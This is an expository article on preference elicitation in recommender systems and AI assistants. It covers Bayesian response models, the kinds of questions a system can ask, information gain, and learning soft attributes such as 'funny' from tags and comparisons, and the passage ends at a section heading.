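# Preference elicitation for recommenders and AI assistants

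## What preference elicitation is and how it is modelled

Preference elicitation means asking people questions and using the answers to estimate what they want. It developed in decision analysis and market research. Designers now build it into recommender systems, which pick films, products or articles for their users, and into AI assistants, which write replies to requests. The questions are useful only if the answers can change what the system recommends or writes.

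When a new user signs up for a film service, the service has ratings from thousands of other people but no information about the new user. It could recommend its most popular titles. It could also show the user a few films and ask which appeals most, or ask whether they would like something funnier.

Two people can send an assistant an identically worded request and need different answers. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two people who ask for the best way to treat lower back pain. One is a physiotherapist who wants anatomical detail and evidence-based treatment protocols. The other has no medical background and wants simple steps in plain language. A reply that suits one would hinder the other, and neither is likely to mention their background unprompted.

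Recommenders and AI assistants both face a cold start when they have no history for a user or a kind of task. A long history with the user does not always solve this. Bose and colleagues point out that the same person may want rigorous derivations in mathematics and intuitive explanations in biology, so an assistant with a year of someone's algebra questions still faces a cold start when that person first asks about biology.

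### Asking and watching

Most recommenders record what people click, rate and buy, and predict each user's taste from the records of similar users, a method called collaborative filtering. Viappiani and Boutilier (2020), in *On the Equivalence of Optimal Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Query Sets*, call such systems passive because they learn about preferences as a by-product of making recommendations. This approach requires no effort from the user and suits someone who plays forty songs a week. It is much less useful for someone buying one car or asking one question about a sore back, because there is no series of past choices to learn from.

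An active system asks the user questions and revises its estimate after each answer. Biyik, Yao and colleagues (2023) separate the two approaches in the same way for film recommenders in *Preference Elicitation with Soft Attributes in Interactive Recommendation*. A star rating can belong to either approach, depending on whether the user volunteered it or the service asked for it. The distinction is even less clear in shops such as CritiqueShop, described by Viappiani and Boutilier, which shows a recommended product with several alternatives beneath it. Clicking "I like this" on an alternative makes it the new recommendation and also updates the shop's model of what the shopper values. The slate (the small set of items shown) therefore serves as both a recommendation and a question.

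Answering questions takes users' time and attention, so much of the work in the field aims to ask fewer of them. A good decision seldom requires knowing all of someone's preferences. Boutilier (2002) explains in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* that some outcomes cannot occur in the case at hand and others barely affect which option is best, so the system can leave their value unknown.

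### The parts of the model

*Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation* (Vendrov, Lu and colleagues, 2019) models preference elicitation with six parts: the items, the user's utility function, a prior belief about that function, the queries the system can ask, the possible responses to each query, and a response model.

A film service can offer a comedy, a thriller or a comedy-thriller. Tonight's user wants either humour or suspense. Utility is a number for how much a given user values a given item:

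| | Comedy | Thriller | Comedy-thriller |
|---|---|---|---|
| User wants humour (probability 0.6) | 10 | 2 | 7 |
| User wants suspense (probability 0.4) | 2 | 10 | 7 |

The probabilities 0.6 and 0.4 are the service's belief, its probability distribution over what the user might want. This belief is called the prior before the user answers and the posterior afterwards. The service might base its prior on what other new users turned out to want.

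Averaging each film's utility over the belief gives its expected utility, which is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.8 for the comedy, 5.2 for the thriller and 7 for the comedy-thriller. A service that had to choose now should offer the comedy-thriller, even though it isn't the user's favourite in either case.

Suppose it asks first: "funnier or tenser?" A query is any one question put to the user, and a response model is the assumed probability of each answer, given what the user wants. Here the user answers correctly 90% of the time and otherwise slips. Bayes' rule turns the answer into a new belief:

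$$P(\text{want}\mid\text{answer})=\frac{P(\text{answer}\mid\text{want})\,P(\text{want})}{P(\text{answer})}$$

"Funnier" can come from a humour-seeker answering correctly, with probability 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54, or from a suspense-seeker answering wrongly, with probability 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04. The probability of humour therefore rises from 0.6 to 0.54 / 0.58, or 0.93. "Tenser" can come from a suspense-seeker answering correctly, with probability 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, or from a humour-seeker answering wrongly, with probability 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06, so the probability of suspense rises from 0.4 to 0.36 / 0.42, or 0.86. This is lower than 0.93 because humour was more likely before the question, which is equally reliable for both preferences. "Funnier" changes the recommendation to the comedy, and "tenser" changes it to the thriller.

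Each posterior serves as the prior for the next answer. Vendrov and colleagues make the usual assumption that a user's answers are independent once the utility function is fixed. Under that assumption, asking the same question again and hearing "funnier" again would raise the posterior from 0.93 to 0.99. That increase is too large if the user misunderstood the question, because they would probably misunderstand it the same way again.

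Real systems replace the two types with a continuum. Vendrov and colleagues describe each item by a list of numbers, called its embedding, and each user by a matching list of weights. A model can learn the embeddings from data. Utility is the sum of the products, $u(x)=w_1x_1+\dots+w_dx_d$, and the belief is a distribution over the weights $w$. Biyik and colleagues use a Gaussian (a bell curve in many dimensions) for each user, partly because mood and setting change what the same person wants from one session to the next. A belief structured this way lets the system learn about several preferences from one answer. Bose and colleagues note that people who want detailed explanations often value worked examples too, so an answer about detail also shifts the probability that the user wants examples.

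### How answers depend on wants

In the simplest response model, the user always names the better option. A single answer of "funnier" would then set the probability of humour to 1, and no later answer could lower it. The 90% rule allows for mistakes at a constant rate. Boutilier used the same idea, with a fixed error rate for each type of query. But people make more mistakes when two options are nearly equal to them, and a constant rate doesn't account for this.

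The logistic model ties the error rate to the gap in utility. For a comparison between items $a$ and $b$,

$$P(a \text{ over } b)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(u(a)-u(b))/\tau}}$$

Many papers call this the Bradley–Terry model, and developers also use it when they train language models on people's choices between responses. The noise parameter $\tau$, or temperature, sets how large a gap must be before the choice becomes predictable. As $\tau$ falls towards zero the user always picks the better item, and as it grows the choice approaches a coin toss. Viappiani and Boutilier give two reference points: when the gap equals $\tau$ the user picks the worse item just over 26% of the time, and when the gap is five times $\tau$, less than 1% of the time. (They write the parameter as a multiplier, so in their formulas a large value means little noise.)

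If the film service asks a user to choose directly between the comedy and the thriller, the gap is 8 for either type of user, and a $\tau$ of about 3.64 reproduces the 90% rate. With the same $\tau$, a humour-seeker choosing between the comedy and the comedy-thriller, where the gap is only 3, picks the comedy about 70% of the time. A constant-error model would give the answers to both questions the same weight.

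For a choice from a slate $S$ of several items, the multinomial logit extends the same formula:

$$P(x \text{ from } S)=\frac{e^{u(x)/\tau}}{\sum_{y\in S}e^{u(y)/\tau}}$$

With all three films on the slate, the humour-seeker picks the comedy 65% of the time, the comedy-thriller 28% and the thriller 7%. The comedy is still nine times as likely as the thriller, as it was when they were the only two options. This follows Luce's choice axiom, under which the odds between two items do not depend on what else is on offer. Viappiani and Boutilier acknowledge that the axiom is controversial. It gives implausible predictions when some items are near-duplicates. Someone who likes a certain comedy and a certain thriller equally will pick each half the time. If a second, almost identical comedy is added, the formula gives each film a third, so the thriller's share falls even though the person's interest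 in thrillers has not changed. A system that shows slates of near-identical films and updates by this formula will draw wrong conclusions.

Researchers have disagreed about where the noise in people's choices comes from. Psychologists, following Thurstone in 1927 and Luce in 1959, took choice itself to be partly random, while the economist Daniel McFadden took each person's choice to be deterministic and attributed the randomness to what the analyst does not know about the person or the options (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2000, *The Scientific Contributions of James Heckman and Daniel McFadden*). The textbook *Discrete Choice Methods with Simulation* (2009) writes McFadden's view as $U=V+\varepsilon$, where $U$ is the person's utility from an option, $V$ is the part the researcher can model, and $\varepsilon$ is the part treated as random. The logit formula follows if $\varepsilon$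 has the bell-like extreme value distribution, and McFadden proved in 1974 that the formula also requires this distribution.

If the noise comes from slips, repeating a question helps to average them out. If it comes from something the system has failed to record, such as the user's dislike of one actor, the user will give the same answer again, and only a different question will help.

Choice data also leave the size of the noise undetermined. Bierlaire's *Derivation of the logit model* shows that only the ratio of utility to noise affects the predictions. Halving both $\tau$ and every number in the film table leaves every choice probability the same. Analysts usually fix the noise at 1. This does not change how films are ranked, but it is a problem for anyone who wants to weigh a gain in utility against the annoyance of another question, because choices between films do not put the two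 on a common scale.

Users may not have a settled utility function to find. Viappiani and Boutilier grant that people struggle to put numbers on their own utilities, and that work in behavioural economics suggests people often construct preferences while deciding. They defend the utility function as a methodological convenience, and argue that a system still has to uncover preferences however they arose. That seems right but incomplete. If being asked "funnier or tenser?" puts the user in the mood for a comedy, there was no earlier preference against which the answer could be 90% likely to be correct.

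### Where the Bayesian formulation came from

The idea of holding a probability distribution over someone's utilities, and choosing questions by how much the answers would improve a decision, developed in medicine. *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* (Chajewska, Koller and Parr, 2000) applied it to prenatal testing. Two tests could detect chromosomal abnormalities such as Down's syndrome, and both raised the risk of miscarriage. The right choice depends on how a woman weighs those outcomes, but clinicians often assumed one "universal" utility function and so recommended testing for all women over 35.

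The textbook alternative was an interview made of standard gambles. For each outcome, the interviewer asks whether the patient would rather have it for certain or take a gamble with probability $p$ of the best outcome and $1-p$ of the worst, and varies $p$ until the answer changes. The prenatal model had 108 outcomes, so the interview would have been long.

Chajewska and colleagues instead treated a new patient's utilities as a draw from a distribution estimated from earlier patients. Their program asked about the gamble expected to improve the decision most, updated the distribution, and stopped once the expected loss from making a recommendation without further questions fell below a threshold. They tested it on utility functions that an earlier study had collected from 51 pregnant women, estimating the initial distribution from four fifths of them and testing on the rest. With a loose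 threshold, the program needed 2.3 to 3.9 questions on average, depending on the mother's age, and lost 0.01 to 0.04 of utility on a scale from 0 to 1. A stricter threshold took 5.9 to 9.0 questions and cut the loss to 0.015 or less. The gambles also tended to be far from the patient's point of indifference, and people find such gambles easiest to answer and make the fewest errors on them.

Some recommendations were considerably worse than average, including one under the loose threshold that lost 0.28 in utility. The program used recorded utilities, so no woman went through the short interview itself.

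Boutilier's 2002 paper keeps the belief and the update but changes the planning. It models elicitation as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard model for making a series of decisions when the true state can't be observed directly. The hidden state is the user's utility function, which stays fixed while the system's belief about it changes. At each step the system either asks a query, which carries a penalty, or makes a decision, which ends the process.

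A method that looks only one question ahead can fail when questions are useful only in combination. In Boutilier's example, six outcomes form a ring. The user values one neighbouring pair at 0.9 or more each and the other four at almost nothing, but the system does not know which pair. A seventh, safe outcome is worth about 0.75. Each risky decision leads to one of two neighbouring outcomes with equal chance. If the user confirms a liking for outcome six, two candidate pairs remain, and the risky decision for either is worth about 0.725 on average, which is less than the safe outcome. A second answer would identify the pair and allow a decision worth about 0.95. The method does not consider that second answer, so it assigns no value to any question, asks nothing, and recommends the safe outcome.

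This formulation required so much computation that Boutilier could only approximate the solution, and the preliminary program frequently got stuck in loops or asked nonsensical questions. Vendrov and colleagues, who wanted to handle far larger sets of items, went back to looking only one question ahead. But the formulation has lasted, and Bose and colleagues use it for AI assistants, where the hidden state is a profile of how the user wants a reply written, such as how detailed or technical it should be and in what tone. Each of their tasks had 20 to 30 such criteria, and the average user cared about two to four of them.

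### The choices a designer faces

In modelling the user, a designer first decides what has utility, where the prior comes from, and whether to use probabilities at all. Viappiani and Boutilier also develop a method without probabilities, which keeps only a set of utility functions the user might have and recommends the item with the smallest worst-case loss. In the film example, this is the comedy-thriller, which can fall short of the user's favourite by at most 3, while either of the other films can fall short by 8. The method needs no prior, but it works poorly when the user gives mistaken answers.

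The system can ask the user for a rating, a comparison, a pick from a slate, an opinion on a soft attribute, or a reply in their own words. A soft attribute is a quality, such as "funny", that items have in degrees and that people can disagree about. Each kind of question needs its own response model.

The designer then needs a rule for choosing the next query. The rule can score each query by information gain, which is how much the answer is expected to reduce uncertainty, or by expected value of information (EVOI), which is how much the answer is expected to improve the final recommendation. The designer also needs a stopping rule to decide whether a confidence of 0.93 is enough or one more question is worth the user's patience.

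After users answer, someone has to check that their answers mean what the response model assumes. For example, a user who types "funnier" may have meant funnier than the last film they saw. The last step is testing, with either real people or simulated users, which are programs that answer in a person's place. Testing with a simulated user that makes mistakes exactly as often as the response model predicts cannot show that the model is wrong.

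## Choosing the kind of question

The film service could ask a new user to rate a film from one to five stars, to choose between two films, or to pick one from a row of six. It could ask how much they care about humour, or show them a film and let them reply "like this but funnier". Or it could just ask what they feel like watching. These questions differ in how much information the answers provide and how much effort and prior knowledge they require from the user.

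### Rating an item

Ratings show which of two films someone prefers and roughly by how much. If they give one nine out of ten and the other four, the second is probably not worth recommending. But they must already know the films. *Recommending And Evaluating Choices In A Virtual Community Of Use* (Hill, Stead and colleagues, 1995) describes a film recommender, run by email, that sent each new user a list of 500 titles to rate from 1 to 10. Half were popular films, so that people would have seen enough of them to rate.

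To find out how reliable the ratings were, Hill and colleagues asked 100 early users to rate the same list again six weeks later. Twenty-two replied. Three sent back exactly the same ratings as before, which the researchers took for copies and discarded. For the other 19, the first and second ratings correlated at 0.83.

This limits how well any system can predict ratings. Noise in both the test and the retest lowers the correlation between them to 0.83, but a perfect prediction of someone's real opinion would be compared with only one noisy rating. The best possible correlation is therefore √0.83, or about 0.91. The researchers' method reached 0.62, so noise was not yet the main obstacle. The 0.83 is a rough figure from a few volunteers. Some may have remembered their first ratings, which would raise it, or changed their minds about a film, which would lower it.

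The correlation between two rounds of ratings also hardly changes if someone rates every film a point lower the second time. This shift matters when a system compares one person's seven with another's. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014) lists it among the calibration problems of scores, since some people rate more generously than others and their habits can change over time.

Finer rating scales capture more information about preferences, but only up to a point. *How Many Bits Per Rating* (Kluver, Nguyen and colleagues, 2012) used data from an earlier experiment to estimate that each rating carried 0.423 bits of information about preferences on a two-point scale, 0.825 on a six-point scale and 0.813 on a ten-point scale. A ten-point rating could in principle carry 3.3 bits, so most of its capacity goes unused. Because people answer faster on coarse scales such as thumbs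 up or down, the paper proposes judging scales by "preference bits per second". By its estimates, a six-point scale does better on this measure than a two-point scale unless each rating takes almost twice as long.

### Comparing two items

Although a comparison carries at most one bit, people's scores are not necessarily as informative as their comparisons. In the experiments in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, scores often had significantly more noise per answer than comparisons did. People apparently do not compare two things by scoring each one in their heads and checking which number is larger. If they did, scores would always be at least as informative, because anyone can sort scores into comparisons, and sorting cannot add information.

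*Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) reports that comparing was faster than scoring in all seven tasks tested. The median completion time for the quickest task was 31 seconds with comparisons and 70 with scores, and for the slowest it was 316 and 525. In most of the tasks, converting people's scores into comparisons also produced more errors than asking for comparisons directly.

*Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (2020) reanalysed six experiments of this kind, run on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk, and found stronger evidence of a difference between direct comparisons and scores converted to comparisons in the more subjective tasks, such as judging taglines or search results. Since taste in films is at least as subjective, this favours direct comparisons for preference elicitation. The evidence is indirect, though,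 because the test results also depend on the number of answers, which ranged from 388 to 1,000 per experiment.

*Comparisons Instead of Ratings* (Jones, Brun and Boyer, 2011) found comparisons almost 20% more stable over time than ratings. Some of that difference may come from the format, since a comparison has fewer possible answers than a rating scale and so leaves less room to answer differently the second time.

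*Initial Perspectives From Preferences Expressed Through Comparisons*, by the same researchers, discusses the drawbacks of comparisons. One is the number of possible questions, since thirty films make 435 pairs. Another is that answers can be circular, with someone preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Comparisons also don't show how much a user likes either item. In the logistic model, only the difference in utility matters, so a user who loves both films and a user who can't stand either may give identical answers.

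### Choosing from a slate

Picking one film out of six shows that the user prefers it to the other five, but the user has to consider all six. The logit formula also makes the choice easy to misread when several of the films are nearly the same, because of the flaw described earlier.

In *Choice-Based Preference Elicitation for Collaborative Filtering Recommender Systems*, Loepp, Hussein and Ziegler (2014) had users choose between two small sets of films, so that nobody needed to know every title. Their system reduces other people's ratings to a few numbers per film, called latent factors. These have no labels, but one might separate lowbrow action films from dark, serious ones. For each factor, the system shows one set of films that score low on it and one set that score high. It picks fairly well-known films that are close to average on the other factors. The user chooses a set or answers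 "don't care". After five choices, the system recommends the films closest to the position the user has reached.

Thirty-five people tried this method and three others: a list of popular films, free searching, and recommendations based on rating ten films. They judged each on a seven-point scale. They found the effort of choosing between sets more acceptable than that of rating films (6.2 against 5.2) and felt more in control (5.6 against 4.5). The recommended films also seemed to fit their tastes better (5.5 against 4.7), but this difference was not statistically significant. Part of the difference in effort must come from answering five questions instead of ten.

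Free searching scored highest for fit, at 6.2, and lowest for effort, at 3.5. Participants had to find six films that way, more than most people want for one evening. They said they preferred to search when they had some idea of what they wanted and to choose between sets when they had none.

### Stating an attribute or its importance

"Do you want a comedy?" has an advantage over any question about a particular film, because one answer affects the ranking of the whole catalogue. The cost is that users have to translate what they want into the designer's categories. Viappiani, Faltings and Pu (2006), in *Preference-based Search using Example-Critiquing with Suggestions*, show how this goes wrong with a student looking for housing:

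| Option | Rent (Swiss francs) | Type | Minutes to university | Furnished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | room | 17 | yes |
| B | 500 | room | 32 | yes |
| C | 600 | apartment | 14 | no |
| D | 600 | studio | 5 | no |
| E | 650 | apartment | 32 | no |
| F | 700 | studio | 2 | yes |
| G | 800 | apartment | 7 | no |

The student wants a low rent, no furniture and a journey of under ten minutes. No option satisfies all three perfectly, and the best compromise is D, a studio. Suppose the system first asks whether she wants a room, a studio or an apartment. She doesn't care, but she answers "apartment" because she guesses that apartments are the most likely to be unfurnished. The system then favours C or G over D. Decision analysts call her stated preference for an apartment a means objective, because it stands in for her wish for an unfurnished place.

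Questions about importance are harder still. A traditional interview asks for trade-offs, such as whether a 30-square-metre home an hour from the centre is better than a 20-square-metre one five minutes away. Enough such answers give a precise utility function. However, Viappiani and colleagues note that even professionals give incomplete and inconsistent answers without training. The researchers still expect such interviews to do better than their own method when people who understand their preferences well face very important decisions.

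### Critiquing a suggestion

Example-critiquing shows the user a real option and lets them object to it. The student first says only that she wants a low rent, and the system shows her A. She replies that she wants something unfurnished, and it shows C. She then asks for a journey of under ten minutes, and it shows D.

This works only if the system keeps the earlier critiques. A simpler version looks each time at the options that satisfy the latest critique and picks the one most similar to the current option. It would go from A to C, then to G for the shorter journey, and back to C when she complained about the rent, so she would never see D.

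Viappiani and colleagues store each critique as a soft constraint, a function that measures how badly an option violates it. If a user wants at least 30 square metres but could live with slightly less, the violation for a flat of $x$ square metres might be:

$$c(x)=\begin{cases}1 & x<25\\0.2\,(30-x) & 25\le x\le 30\\0 & x>30\end{cases}$$

A flat of 28 square metres violates this critique by 0.4. The system can add up the violations of all the critiques so far and rank the options by the total. Users can revise or delete a critique at any point, and they never have to state a preference about an attribute they haven't thought about.

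The weakness is that people react to what they see. Someone who asks for a cheap laptop and sees only models weighing three kilograms may never mention weight, because nothing on the screen shows that lighter ones exist. Viappiani and colleagues therefore show suggestions alongside the best matches. A good suggestion is an option that would probably become the best match if the user stated one more preference.

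In the housing example, suppose the student has mentioned only the rent. For each other attribute $i$, the system estimates the probability $P_i$ that she has a preference about it, and the probability $\delta_i$ that such a preference would lift an option above everything that now beats it. The chance that at least one unstated preference would do so is

$$p=1-\prod_i (1-P_i\,\delta_i)$$

Option D has $\delta$ values of 0.5 for type, 0.2 for distance and 0.5 for furniture. With every $P_i$ set to 0.5, this gives $p=1-0.75\times0.9\times0.75=0.49$. C comes next with 0.45. E scores zero because each thing it offers is available in a cheaper option: C is also an unfurnished apartment, and B is just as far away. A rule that selected only for variety would choose E, because it differs from A in every respect.

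In simulations with nine preferences to discover, this method uncovered 91% to 97% of them, compared with 54% to 57% for a method that maximised variety. The first method assumes that users mention a hidden preference whenever it would make a suggestion optimal. The simulated users always did this, so the studies with people matter more.

Viappiani and colleagues put a housing search tool online for students in the winter of 2004–2005. One version showed the six best matches, and the other showed three matches and three suggestions. Among 63 active users, those who saw suggestions added an average of 1.46 preferences to their initial ones, compared with 0.64 for the others. Both groups went through about three rounds.

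Forty students then used both versions under supervision. Afterwards they read through all 100 listings and named the one they liked best. Of those who began without suggestions, 45% had found it on their first search, and 80% had after searching again with suggestions. Of those who began with suggestions, 72% had found it on their first search, and 67% had after searching again without them. The paper's headline improvement of "up to 78%" is the relative rise from 45% to 80%, which includes the benefit of a second search. It is fairer to compare the first searches, 45% against 72%. The difference is still large, but each group had only about 20 people.

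### Open questions

An open question such as "what are you looking for?" lets people mention things the designer never thought to list. It suits someone with a definite goal but is harder for someone who doesn't know what is available, because it gives them nothing to react to. Viappiani and colleagues describe a restaurant adviser that reduced this problem. When it asked what type of food they wanted, users could name one, say they didn't care, or ask what the choices were.

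People also leave out some of their preferences. Users of the online housing tool began by stating only two or three, although the tool allowed for ten attributes. A system that treats everything unmentioned as unimportant will therefore make mistakes. Any system also has to interpret what people do say, and designers now often use a language model for this.

### Why questions should be easy to answer

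Some questions are useless in practice because people can't answer them reliably, even though a correct answer would be informative. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan et al., 2019) gives the example of a household robot that could reach for a plate at any speed up to 10 metres per second. If every speed is equally likely to be the user's favourite, a correct answer to whether 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second is better would rule out half the possibilities, but nobody can tell those two speeds apart.

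Many earlier systems chose questions by "volume removal", the share of possibilities that an answer is expected to rule out. Bıyık and colleagues proved that a question whose options are all identical gets the highest score under this rule. When two options are identical, the user is equally likely to pick either one, whatever they want. The rule treats this as removing half the possibilities, although the answer leaves the system's belief unchanged. Earlier systems avoided such questions largely because their search procedures failed to find the best-scoring one.

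Information gain avoids this problem without any separate measure of difficulty. It is the difference between two uncertainties:

$$\text{gain}=H(\text{answer})-\mathbb{E}_{w}\big[H(\text{answer}\mid w)\big]$$

Here $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits, and $w$ is what the user wants. The first term measures how unsure the system is about the answer. The second measures how unsure it would still be if it knew exactly what the user wanted. This remaining uncertainty reflects the user's own hesitation. A good question has an answer that the system can't predict but the user can give with confidence.

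In the film example, if the service asks the user to choose between the comedy and the thriller, the first term is 0.98 bits and the second is 0.47, so the gain is 0.51 bits. If it offers the comedy and the comedy-thriller instead, the answer is slightly harder to predict, and the first term rises to 1.00. But both types of user hesitate more, which raises the second term to 0.82. The gain falls to 0.18 bits, so it would take about three of these questions to yield as much as one of the first kind.

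Bıyık and colleagues tested the two rules with 15 people on simulated driving and throwing tasks and with 12 people on a real robot arm. Each participant answered 15 questions from each rule in random order, without knowing which rule had produced each question. Participants found the information-gain questions easier in every task. In the two simulated tasks, they also preferred the behaviour the system learned from their answers to those questions.

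Adding an "about equal" option for users who can't decide reduced wrong answers in simulation, but the user study did not include this option.

All this depends on the response model correctly predicting which choices people find easy. In the model, a choice is easy when the gap in utility is large, but someone who has seen neither of two films will find it hard to choose between them, however large the gap.

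### Telling the user what the question is for

A comparison can also be hard because the options differ in several ways and the user doesn't know which difference matters. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, studied this with a robot arm carrying a mug of coffee. The robot first learns from demonstrations, but the person giving them may keep the mug away from a laptop and pay little attention to how close it comes to people. The demonstrations then mislead the robot about how close to people the mug should be.

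The researchers changed the prior by keeping what the demonstrations showed about well-taught features, discarding what they showed about neglected ones, and assuming that irrelevant features have almost no weight. With this prior, choosing by information gain produces comparisons that differ mainly in the neglected features. Before the comparisons, the researchers also told users plainly which feature the robot was uncertain about and asked them to focus on it.

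Twelve people tried the old and new priors, each with and without explanations, and answered ten comparisons for each of two tasks. The new prior and the explanations each significantly improved what the robot learned (p < 0.001 for both), and their combined effect was larger than the sum of their separate effects (p = 0.002). The explanations also made the questions easier to answer and reduced the reported workload. The new prior targeted the questions better but had no effect on workload.

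Participants did not feel significantly better able to express what the robot needed to learn, and their rankings of the four versions showed no clear preference. One participant was unsure how much weight to give the named feature relative to the others, and another liked balancing the features without guidance. Merker and colleagues saw a related problem in simulation. When the demonstrations had neglected only one feature, explanations helped at first, but performance later declined because the answers did not show how to balance that feature against the rest.

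The study assigned participants goals instead of asking for their own, and the robot always had a correct list of the neglected features. A real system could get that list wrong and direct the user's attention to the wrong features. For example, a film service that told users to think only about humour could misdirect someone who cared mostly about length.

### Query types compared

| Query | Best use | Main weakness |
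|---|---|---|
| Rate an item | The user knows many of the items, and the system needs to know whether they are good enough to recommend | People use the scale differently and change their answers |
| Compare two items | Subjective judgements that people can make quickly | At most one bit per answer, and no sign of whether the user likes either item |
| Choose from a slate | The user has no particular goal but recognises what appeals | More to read, and near-duplicates distort the result |
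| State an attribute or its importance | An important decision by someone who knows the field and their own preferences | Users may name a stand-in for what they really want |
| Critique a suggestion | The user is unfamiliar with what is available | Users may overlook a quality that all the examples share |
| Answer an open question | The user has a definite goal that the designer could not have listed | People leave out much of what matters, and the system has to interpret their words |

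## Asking about subjective qualities of items

A film service that asks "would you like something funnier?" can use the answer only if it can compare films by how funny they are. It can look up a film's length or director, but no database holds a correct value for "funny". The service has to estimate how funny each film is from other people's ratings, tags and reviews. Because the user may mean something different by the word, the service is uncertain about both what the user wants and what "funny" means.

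### What yes-or-no tags miss

Balog, Radlinski and Karatzoglou (2021), in *On Interpretation and Measurement of Soft Attributes for Recommendation*, define a soft attribute as a property that one item can meaningfully be said to have more of than another, and that is not a verifiable fact on which everyone could agree. "Violent" and "predictable" meet both conditions, while a film's director meets neither. A soft attribute need not apply to every item. "Realistic CGI" is a soft attribute even though many films have no CGI.

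Film sites have long collected tags, which are short labels that users attach to films. A tag marks a film as violent without showing how violent it is, so it can't help someone who wants a film slightly milder than the one they just saw. A missing tag is also hard to interpret, because the film may not be violent or users may not have thought to add the label. Popular films get more tags, and many sites suggest labels that earlier users chose, which encourages people to use one word for different things. Tags also don't cover all the words people use to talk about films. Only 47% of the soft attributes that Balog and colleagues studied appeared in a standard tag collection from MovieLens, a film-rating site.

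### Sorting films against an anchor

Balog and colleagues took their attributes from more than 500 recorded conversations about films. They searched for remarks containing "more", "less" or "too", discarded those that people found hard to interpret, and sampled 60 of the 173 attributes that remained.

They then recruited crowd workers, who first marked which of 300 popular films they had seen. For each attribute, such as violence, a worker saw one of those films as an anchor and usually ten others. The worker dragged each of the others into one of three groups: less violent than the anchor, about as violent, or more violent. If three films go into "less", three into "about the same" and four into "more", the task produces 40 ordered pairs and six ties. The researchers avoided extreme films as anchors because almost every film would be less violent than the most violent one.

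The 5,991 completed tasks produced 249,863 pairwise preferences, of which 52,352 were ties. To measure how subjective each attribute was, Balog and colleagues looked at pairs of films that more than one person had judged:

| Attribute | Agreement score | Approximate share of opposite answers |
|---|---|---|
| Scary | 0.962 | 8% |
| Funny | 0.949 | 10% |
| Romantic | 0.885 | 23% |
| Original | 0.808 | 38% |
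| Boring | 0.791 | 42% |
| Overrated | 0.766 | 47% |

The last column follows from their formula, and it shows much more disagreement than the scores suggest. For one pair of films, the formula simplifies to

$$\text{agreement}=1-2pq$$

where $p$ is the share of raters who placed the first film higher and $q$ the share who placed the second higher. A rater who answers "about the same" counts as agreeing with everyone, which raises the score. This has a limited effect here, because ties were rare among these repeated judgements (6 of 617 for "scary" and 26 of 596 for "overrated"). The bottom of the scale matters more. Two raters who contradict each other give $p=q=0.5$ and a score of 0.5 instead of 0. Most pairs had only two raters, and two people tossing coins would average 0.75. The 0.766 for "overrated" is therefore close to no agreement at all.

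Balog and colleagues also tested how well various methods could rank films by each attribute. They compared each ranking with the workers' answers, using a version of a standard rank correlation:

$$G'=\frac{R-W}{R+W}$$

$R$ is the number of pairs the ranking orders correctly, and $W$ is the number it orders incorrectly. Pairs with one film in "more" and the other in "less" count double, and pairs from the same group don't count. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores about 0. For comparison, the researchers ran a conventional test, which checked only whether tagged films ranked above untagged ones.

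| Method | Test with tags | Test with sorted films |
|---|---|---|
| Search each film's reviews for the attribute | 0.733 to 0.800 | 0.110 to 0.136 |
| Find films similar to the top search results | 0.404 to 0.471 | 0.087 to 0.101 |
| Learn from the top and bottom search results | 0.517 to 0.539 | 0.194 to 0.200 |
| Learn from other workers' sorted films | not tested | 0.485 |

A plain text search puts only about 56% of the weighted pairs in the right order on the sorted films, where guessing would get 50%, although it appears to nearly solve the problem on the tag test. Learning from people's comparisons raises this to about 74%, and about 20 workers per attribute were enough to get close to that result. The method did worse on attributes with low agreement, as expected, because it produced one ranking for everybody and no single ranking can match people who disagree.

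### Finding a direction for a word

Both learning methods in the table try to find a direction in the space of film embeddings such that films further along it have more of the attribute. *Discovering Personalized Semantics for Soft Attributes in Recommender Systems* (Göpfert, Haig and colleagues, 2022) develops this idea using concept activation vectors (CAVs). Been Kim and colleagues introduced CAVs in 2018 to examine image classifiers. Given pictures with and without stripes, their method finds a direction in the network's internal numbers that separates the two sets, then measures how strongly that direction affects the classification "zebra".

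For films, the procedure starts with an ordinary collaborative-filtering model, which learns embeddings of films and users from ratings alone, without any data about humour.

The next step is to collect examples of the word. Films that a user tagged "funny" are positive examples, and films that the same user gave only other tags are negative examples. People who never use the tag contribute no examples, since its absence from their films doesn't indicate whether those films are funny.

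A logistic classifier then learns to separate the positive examples from the negative ones:

$$P(\text{film } i \text{ is funny})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-v\cdot x_i}}$$

Here $x_i$ is the film's embedding and $v$ is a list of weights, which becomes the CAV for "funny". The product $v\cdot x_i$ gives every film a funniness score, including films nobody has tagged.

Suppose the embeddings have only two numbers and the classifier learns the weights (1, −0.5):

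| Film | Embedding | Funny score |
|---|---|---|
| Slapstick comedy | (0.9, 0.2) | 0.80 |
| Dark comedy | (0.6, 0.7) | 0.25 |
| Courtroom drama | (0.1, 0.8) | −0.30 |

If a user shown the dark comedy asks for something funnier, the system can add a small multiple of (1, −0.5) to its estimate of that user's tastes. Every film's predicted rating then changes in proportion to its funny score.

Because the ratings model stays fixed, a designer can add a new word at any time using a fairly small number of tags. The method can also suggest whether a word is worth asking about. Göpfert and colleagues reasoned that if a quality affects what people like, a model trained on ratings will already have learned it. To test this, they invented a tag for films released in odd-numbered years, which should be unrelated to taste. The resulting CAVs were correct on 50.5% to 53.3% of test cases, barely better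 than guessing.

A serious limitation of using a straight direction is that a user's utility can only rise or fall steadily along it. The model can represent a user who wants the most violent films or the least violent ones, but not one who wants somewhat violent films. Göpfert and colleagues addressed this limitation by looking for the direction in an earlier layer of a neural network, where its relation to utility can be curved. On 164 common MovieLens tags, this raised accuracy only from 80.3% to 82.0%.

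### When users mean different things by a word

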